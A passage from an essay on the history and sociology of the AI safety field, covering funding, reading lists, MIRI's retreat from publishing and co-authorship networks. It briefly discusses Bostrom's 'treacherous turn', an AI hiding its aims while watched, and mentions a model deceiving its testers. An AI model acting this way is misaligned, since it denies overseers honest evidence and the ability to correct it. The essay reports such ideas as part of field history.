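In his answers on the forum, Garfinkel added that a system's goals and abilities usually develop together during training. If someone trains a simulated cleaning robot only to minimize dust, it will start doing absurd things long before it can take over the world, so its designers will see their mistake. This is less reassuring if the robot understands that people are watching and hides its aims, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Garfinkel answered that a catastrophe would then happen only if promising training methods still produced murderous systems and nobody could notice the problem until such a system existed. He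 doubted both conditions, but he was judging methods that hardly anyone had tried yet.

He objected to instrumental convergence with the same argument he had made using aeroplane windows. Counting possible designs is a poor way to predict which one people will build, so predictions about an AI's goals should depend on whether the process that produces it favours harmless ones.

These are serious criticisms, but Garfinkel's work came too late to start the change. He gave his first well-known talk on the subject in 2018 and recorded the interview about a year before its release in July 2020. Many of the criticisms were also much older. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, protested that people there had noticed problems with the classic arguments years before. Garfinkel agreed, and said Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He thought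 Christiano's 2018 essay could have appeared in the mid-2000s.

If the objections had been available for ten years, something other than better arguments must explain why people began to act on them around 2017. The newer arguments had not passed a harder test than the old ones, either. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he found some of them more plausible, but that many had been set out only in a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have been comfortable directing millions of dollars on that basis. Bostrom had at least worked out his version in enough detail for someone to criticize it closely.

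By 2020 Garfinkel, a colleague of Bostrom's, was also recommending other writers to beginners. On the forum he suggested starting with *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, and then the chapter on AI in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. For people with a background in computer science he added "Concrete Problems" and two other recent works. Even for the classic argument, which was Bostrom's own, he thought the clearest account might be in a journalist's book, *The AI Does Not Hate You*.

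### New people with other training

Max Daniel thought that a younger generation had arrived, often with a background in machine learning, and that they tended to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI. He thought few individuals had made major changes to their views. His account is plausible because the field had only about 30 people in 2015.

Daniel gave Shah, Garfinkel and Adam Gleave as examples, and Shah objected that none of them had trained in machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Garfinkel was studying international relations. Even Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI and thought machine learning would do more good. Daniel conceded the point, and said that his own background was in pure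 mathematics and that he too had long been sceptical of agent foundations.

If Shah is right, the disagreement came first and the move to machine learning followed. He was speaking about a handful of people and could only guess at most of their motives, but some of the earliest doubters fit his account well. Dewey had worked at FHI and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI, so they already knew the work when they decided to do something else, and were not outsiders who had overlooked the founding texts.

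Newcomers matter more to the later period, when most safety papers at the big conferences came from people with no visible link to the older community. Some may have had a reason to keep their distance from it. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It also believed that some avoided safety research for fear of being associated with MIRI. A machine learning researcher who did take up the subject could cite "Concrete Problems" without that risk.

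### Money and jobs

Spending on AI safety doubled between 2015 and 2016, and *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* forecast another large rise for 2017. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety grew even faster.

| Year | Estimated spending by the whole field | Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $3.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $6.6 million |
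| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | $43.2 million |

The columns measure different things. The totals on the right count each grant in full in the year it was awarded, though grants often pay for several years of work, so one donor can seem to outspend the field it belongs to. The donor's 2015 total was a single contribution of $1,186,000 to a round of research grants run by another non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

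A single grant of $30 million to OpenAI, over three years, made up nearly 70 percent of the 2017 total. The remaining $13.2 million was still twice the amount for 2016. The grant was not mainly for safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how a leading laboratory approached safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The donor also hoped that close ties would make safety work more respectable and create careers for people who wanted to do it. It thought this approach was more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting any particular line of research.

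The grant dates from March 2017, so it can hardly explain what people were saying that summer. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had already given $5.6 million over two years to Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley, eleven times what it gave MIRI. By the end of that year, several key researchers had also left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI. In what was still a tiny field, Google DeepMind then had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them very recent arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had roughly one each.

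The founders' organisations received large grants while the founding texts were losing ground, and MIRI's income from Open Philanthropy rose. FHI received nearly $2 million in the same month as the OpenAI grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). That October, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) explains why. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. On balance, the advice it received still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now saw a better chance that the research would prove extremely valuable. In 2020 it gave MIRI another $7.7 million, fifteen times the 2016 grant.

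Funding also reflected opinions of the research at least as much as it shaped them. Open Philanthropy held back on funding MIRI in 2016 because its advisers doubted MIRI's research. Two of those advisers, Christiano and Amodei, were working at OpenAI when it received the $30 million, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that they shared a house with Karnofsky. The doubts, rival papers and funding are hard to treat as separate causes because some of the same people were behind all three.

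Yudkowsky gives the donor, Open Philanthropy, a larger role. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a discussion from 2025, he invited people to dispute his claim that Open Philanthropy and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI too late and rated the danger too low. He believed these views had controlled funding and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. One reply was that many staff had put the risk above 10 percent and expected AGI within 30 years, and that most of the safety funding was aimed at such scenarios. The discussion also includes a more relevant concession, that getting people to take MIRI seriously had never been a core objective. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the field's growth but did not set out to build the field around its founders. This probably mattered more each year as the grants grew, but the report Yudkowsky complains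 about most, Cotra's long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, dates from 2020.

### Language models came later

In the usual story, language models turned AI safety from a philosophical subject into an experimental one. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who entered the field during the deep learning boom that began in 2012, recalls that before this change, at conferences around 2016, he would tell strangers he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and go back to their own research. He felt they were being polite to him, as though he belonged to a cult.

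Krueger thinks that "Concrete Problems" and the first safety workshop at a major machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy but did not make most researchers worried. In his account, language models finally showed the whole AI community that the problems were real and had practical consequences. This is one person's memory, but it fits the surge in safety papers at the main conferences after 2023.

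However, Max Daniel remembered people discussing the change in summer 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared, so language models cannot have caused it. They do explain much of its later speed, and why so many of the readings that replaced the founders' texts have since been replaced too.

A broader version of the explanation does fit the date. Researchers did not need a chatbot to run experiments, since Christiano and his colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. But deep learning had already been succeeding for years, and Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning had largely overtaken older, hand-programmed AI before *Superintelligence* was published. These systems were necessary, but someone also had to show how to test a worry about superintelligence on a small system.

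The founders' defenders reply that it never mattered which kind of AI people would build. A MIRI employee has said that Yudkowsky's argument concerns any system powerful enough to do what people want from superintelligence, whether its makers program it by hand or train it. That may be correct, but a student who wants to spend a weekend experimenting with a language model would still need something else to read.

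### MIRI's retreat from publishing

MIRI's own plans changed over the same years. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, to run alongside agent foundations. In a later fundraising post, MIRI (2017) said it was beginning to explore further research directions while continuing the older work. A later MIRI summary described 2017 as "a big transitional year", in which the institute took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. By the time others were declaring the founders' model obsolete, the institute behind agent foundations had broadened its own research.

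MIRI then stopped publishing much of what it found. In its *2018 Update*, published that November, MIRI told supporters that it would share less of its research by default and appealed for software engineers to join. It feared that some results might speed up progress towards dangerous AI. Courses could not assign the unpublished work, and researchers outside the institute could not build on it.

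The secrecy was never complete. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced both the new policy and the series on embedded agency by Garrabrant and Demski. One part of that series became required reading in the introductory course three years later. It is also unclear how much the policy kept from readers. A MIRI employee has since said that the institute's big research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but led to essentially nothing. Even if MIRI had published all of it, course designers might have found little to use.

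The retreat helps explain why the change was so hard to reverse, though it cannot have started it, because the retreat began more than a year after the summer of 2017. Laboratories and universities were producing new papers every month, and the course organizers kept replacing old readings with new ones, but MIRI had little new technical work to offer them. By the time it turned from research to communication and policy in 2024, the introductory course had dropped its unit on agent foundations or was about to. The institute's next major text was a book for the general public.

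## Did authority spread out, or did it pass to new holders?

In 2024 FHI closed and MIRI turned away from technical research. Neither of the founders' institutes was still producing research that newcomers could study, and no institution formally took over their role.

The first argument that authority spread out is the number of people involved. The readings in the early introductory course and the links on LessWrong were spread across many writers, and the papers in *What holds AI safety together?* came from hundreds of institutions. The log of 323 events in the field's history lists 24 new organizations in 2024, many of them with five people or fewer.

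These people also disagree in public. Courses pair "AGI Ruin" and "AI 2027" with opposing views. Mechanize's founders chose to answer Yudkowsky, but an interpretability researcher can publish for years without taking a position on his arguments or Bostrom's.

Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, adds that the community has members around the world, in many professions and with very different financial stakes in AI. Frazier, a law professor, thinks this makes it hard to dismiss as insular. However, he counts people as members if they share certain worries about AI, even if they have never used the label, so the group is bound to look varied.

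Counting the authors also doesn't show who selects them. A field can have hundreds of writers and still depend on a few people to decide which ones a beginner reads.

### The people who choose the readings

The main introductory course began as a way to help a struggling reading group in Cambridge. Newcomers came to discuss technical papers, could not follow and did not return, while the regulars kept explaining the same basics. Dewi Erwan and Richard Ngo set out to write a course, which a co-founder of BlueDot remembers as onboarding for that one group. When the pandemic came, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from across the world applied for the second round. Until then, the usual advice to beginners had been to read everything on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective sister site, or to ask a researcher.

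The same co-founder has been frank about how much influence this gave them. In the co-founder's view, people who write a curriculum frame the field's problems as they see them and help others adopt their view of the field. The co-founder held that a field exists once people think about a problem within broadly the same framework, and that a course is an excellent way to create one. The co-founder did not expect everyone to agree with the choice of readings, but thought a published list would at least give critics something specific to criticize.

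BlueDot Impact describes running an independent version of its courses as "largely permissionless". A group may change the readings, exercises and discussion documents if it credits BlueDot and makes clear who is running the course. BlueDot also shares its facilitator training materials and most of its software. It controls admissions only for official cohorts, whose participants must all pass its application process, but it asks independent groups to tell it about any standout participants.

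The Toronto group TAISI's near copy of a BlueDot edition required nothing by Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Someone at BlueDot had already moved *Superintelligence* to the optional list, so the book could be missing from the required reading in Toronto without an organizer there having an opinion about it. By 2026 BlueDot had replaced most of that edition's readings, but a group that kept the old version would still be teaching them.

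Some groups adapt more than they copy. AI Safety USC, a student group at the University of Southern California, combines alignment and governance in one course that draws on outside sources. One of its stated goals is for participants to develop their own views about risks from AI "as opposed to deferring to the views of others". However, *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts and come away believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments, while others notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway. For these students, the reading list has become the authority, whatever its designers intended.

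Even people who want a different course tend to start from the existing ones. After BlueDot dropped agent foundations, the commenter who proposed a course on conceptual alignment expected to borrow heavily from BlueDot's old agent foundations week, the MATS list, MIRI's research guide and parts of the Sequences. BlueDot's co-founder suggested first asking three to five experts what mattered most. The commenter liked the idea and wanted to ask them before showing them a draft, to avoid influencing their answers. A course built this way could bring back some founding texts, but its designer would still choose the experts.

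The designers' power has limits. The five programmes compared earlier share very few core texts, so no designer has set a canon for everyone. Ngo also replaced a reading after one participant objected to it, which Yudkowsky could hardly have done with an essay that thousands of people had already read.

### Are the laboratories at the centre?

Two attempts to map the field produced nearly opposite results. In the log of 323 events, Anthropic is the most connected organization. In the co-authorship network, elite universities are the most central, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind rank much lower even though they have the most papers.

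The log connects an organization to a line of research whenever an event involves both. An event can be a paper, a grant, a public commitment or the founding of a new group. A company that publishes research, revises its safety policy and signs an international pledge gains connections each time, even if no one outside the company took part. The log's compiler also drew on the laboratories' own blogs and announcements, which makes their activities easy to find. Even so, Anthropic's lead is based on only nine of the 82 non-grant events from 2024 to mid-2026.

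The co-authorship network records only work that people did together. If a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, the link between the two gets a weight of

ln(1 + a × b).

A paper with five authors from each of two institutions adds ln 26, or about 3.3. One with nine authors from one institution and one from the other adds ln 10, or about 2.3. A paper whose ten authors all work at Anthropic adds nothing, because there is no second institution. The students then rank institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it has strong links to other high-scoring institutions.

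Both maps can be right, because one shows how much each institution publishes and the other shows which institutions collaborate. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten papers written entirely by its own staff, and a university publishes three, each with a different partner. The laboratory would lead on the first map but have no links on the second.

People who have moved between institutions often connect the rest of the co-author network. Fewer than 10 percent of authors list different affiliations on different papers, but they make up more than 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career rather than leaving graduate school for industry. The field has been compared to a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power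 and legitimacy but remain independent.

One commenter suspected that fellowships such as MATS make universities look more central than they are. These programmes take mentors from universities and companies, and their fellows may list their graduate school as their affiliation even if they did the work elsewhere. The students agreed that this could be a problem and promised to check.

Correcting the affiliations would probably lower the universities' scores, because some of their links would move to the fellowships. It would not by itself make the laboratories less insular, since a paper written entirely by company staff has no affiliation to correct. Adding the fellowship papers that the students missed might make the laboratories less insular, because laboratory employees mentor some of that work. The commenter expected a full search to find 400 to 500 papers, at least twice as many as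 the students used, so neither ranking is settled.

Neither map measures authority directly. A laboratory can publish without outside co-authors and still be read widely, much as Yudkowsky wrote alone and shaped a whole forum. Better evidence would be outside researchers changing their work because of what a laboratory does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* offers a possible example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

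Hendrycks has priorities of his own, and nobody has measured how much of the surge Anthropic caused, but the mechanism is plausible. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the area, joked in 2024 that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza. If a well-known company and a few donors favour a topic, students and their advisers have reasons to follow, even if none of them has read an essay arguing that the topic matters most. This kind of authority works more through jobs and grants than through texts. It is not complete, as Google DeepMind has since withdrawn from some of its own work in the area.

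### The community around the texts

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who studies technology and society, thinks the field's reading matters less than the community that passes it on. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which she wrote with colleagues at Princeton, treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as her collaborators on this research.

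Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues examined four ways the AI safety community forms and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in a podcast interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and asked who was doing AI safety work. They also looked at 80,000 Hours, whose job board sends people to particular employers.

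Ahmed found a fairly small community with a great deal of money from individual billionaires and its own philanthropies. Its members, some of them unpaid, posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work, partly because they thought the problem was urgent. The community had also set up non-profits, think tanks and polling organizations, which brought its ideas to journalists and policymakers. Prizes are part of the same system. Whoever pays for a competition chooses the question and the judges, and can therefore steer the work of everyone who enters.

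Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that these overlapping groups form one coherent community. They started with organizations that had applied to the same fund, which may have favoured that answer, since such organizations are likely to know each other and share some of the fund's aims. Most safety papers at the large machine learning conferences have no visible link to that community, so a study that began with them might have found something much looser. Ahmed is also an open critic who regards much of the concern about extinction as speculative, but she described most of her interviewees as very earnest and said that not all of them identified with effective altruism.

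Her account of what these people read differs from the course lists. She told Overthink that they would start with some blogs, then perhaps read *Superintelligence*, one of William MacAskill's books or Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and that these books became the community's canon. By then BlueDot had cut *Superintelligence* to a single chapter in its core readings, or had removed it from them entirely.

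Both accounts can be accurate if people read the books before they take the course. BlueDot's co-founder recalls that most participants had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before they applied. Ahmed and her colleagues open their paper with an imaginary student who comes across *Superintelligence* in a campus group before taking a job at a technology company. If this is common, the founders' texts still persuade people to join a field whose courses no longer require them, and reading lists would not show that influence.

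The community said little about the study. When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments. One reader found the introduction hard to read and could not identify its main point, the person who had posted it replied that it was not their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. None of them discussed whether the study's description was accurate. One thread is weak evidence of the community's interest, but the paper got more attention from outside. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, for example, relies on it to describe a culture focused on the technical problem of aligning AI.

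Forum members also decide whose arguments people hear. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided machine learning conferences. He reported that some already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, while others did not know how to write conference papers or were too busy. These reasons are understandable for someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years, but they leave a lot of research without criticism from anyone who doubts its premises.

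One member of the Effective Altruism Forum praised the movement for letting anyone publish an idea and have influential people read it. Another agreed, but thought ideas still had to fit what the writer called an orthodoxy, a set of premises such as the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. If that is right, some of the founders' authority stayed with these two claims instead of passing to new people, because newcomers are expected to accept them even if they have never read Bostrom's article.

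### Two fields that seldom write together

The range of accepted views looks even narrower when compared with research on AI ethics, which deals with accountability and with harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers in the two fields rarely work together. A safety course can therefore add dozens of authors without adding anyone who thinks present injustice should come first.

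A small number of people connect the two camps. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 58 percent of them pass through the 1 percent of authors with the most collaborators. The figure was still about 53 percent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific co-authors, which many research fields have.

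The distance between the camps is better evidence of a divide, though the gap is moderate. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. Just over half of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers do not belong neatly to either camp.

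AI ethics and AI safety may be moving closer together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, then measured how similar the two fields' lists were. The similarity increased over the years, mainly because safety papers came to resemble the average ethics paper. Researchers in both fields now worry about unreliable benchmarks, systems that nobody can explain and weak governance.

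Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the trend may have a less interesting cause, since researchers increasingly write with AI tools that may be making all abstracts sound alike. Researchers in two fields can also study the same subjects without reading each other's work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one group can then rediscover the other's ideas without citing them. Ethics and safety researchers could easily miss each other's work on explaining AI decisions. Ethics researchers often ask whether a person who has been refused a loan can understand and challenge the decision, while safety researchers more often want to monitor or control what happens inside the model.

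### Whose word counts?

In the 2020 forum discussion about how views on AI risk had changed, Max Daniel remembered "quite bizarre" cases of deference from 2016 and, to some extent, 2017. Someone would pass on a short, cryptic remark that an acquaintance had heard, supposedly from someone very knowledgeable, and others would discuss at length what it might mean. For a while, people around him were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", meaning they expected advanced AI soon, but it was unclear who these people were or how soon they expected it.

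Daniel thought everyone involved, himself included, would usually have done better to take an online course in machine learning, look up some facts or write down their own reasoning. Garfinkel also thought people had deferred too much, and that they often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members of the community were. Someone who deferred to a leading figure could therefore end up more confident than that figure was.

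These are two people's memories, but they suggest that the laboratories had gained some authority before they had achieved much. OpenAI was less than two years old for most of that period. People took the rumours seriously because those behind them might have seen something that others had not.

Private knowledge is a good reason to trust someone. Yudkowsky published his arguments, so readers could check them instead of taking his word. But an engineer who has watched an unreleased model deceive its testers knows something that others could not learn by reading. On a question such as what a certain model did last week, it would be unreasonable to trust an essayist over the people who tested it.

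But most laboratory employees lack that kind of knowledge about most questions. Access to the best models varies within companies, and Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do. Outsiders also hear only part of what insiders know. From about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most of their comments were about how the work would look. According to a former OpenAI researcher, claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

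This kind of selection makes reassuring results less informative. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses a dangerous flaw a quarter of the time. Someone who starts at even odds that a model has the flaw should lower that to 20 percent after one reassuring result. But suppose the company ran three independent tests of this kind and would publish any reassuring result but no alarming one. If the flaw exists, there is a 58 percent chance (1 − 0.75³) that at least one test misses it, so the reader should lower the estimate only to about 37 percent. An outsider who sees only the published result cannot tell which case applies.

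Companies have an interest in reassuring people, but an insider's alarming remark can be unreliable too. Dramatic warnings can make a product sound powerful, and a rumour may have lost its qualifications by the time it reaches a reading group. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes how closely donors, laboratory staff and independent researchers live and work together in the San Francisco Bay Area. If five friends there share a worry, each may have reached it independently, or they may all have heard it from the same person.

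Readers have more reason to defer to laboratory staff than to an essayist when a named person reports something they saw and others can question them or repeat the test. They have less reason to do so when the insider is anonymous or the claim is a forecast. Nobody has built the much more capable systems that might turn against people, so predictions about whether they would do so depend on argument. Working at a laboratory may improve someone's judgment of that argument, but it does not let them observe the answer. Readers of "AGI Ruin" could at least see each step of Yudkowsky's reasoning and reject the ones they found weak, while people puzzling over OpenAI's timelines in 2016 had no reasoning to examine.
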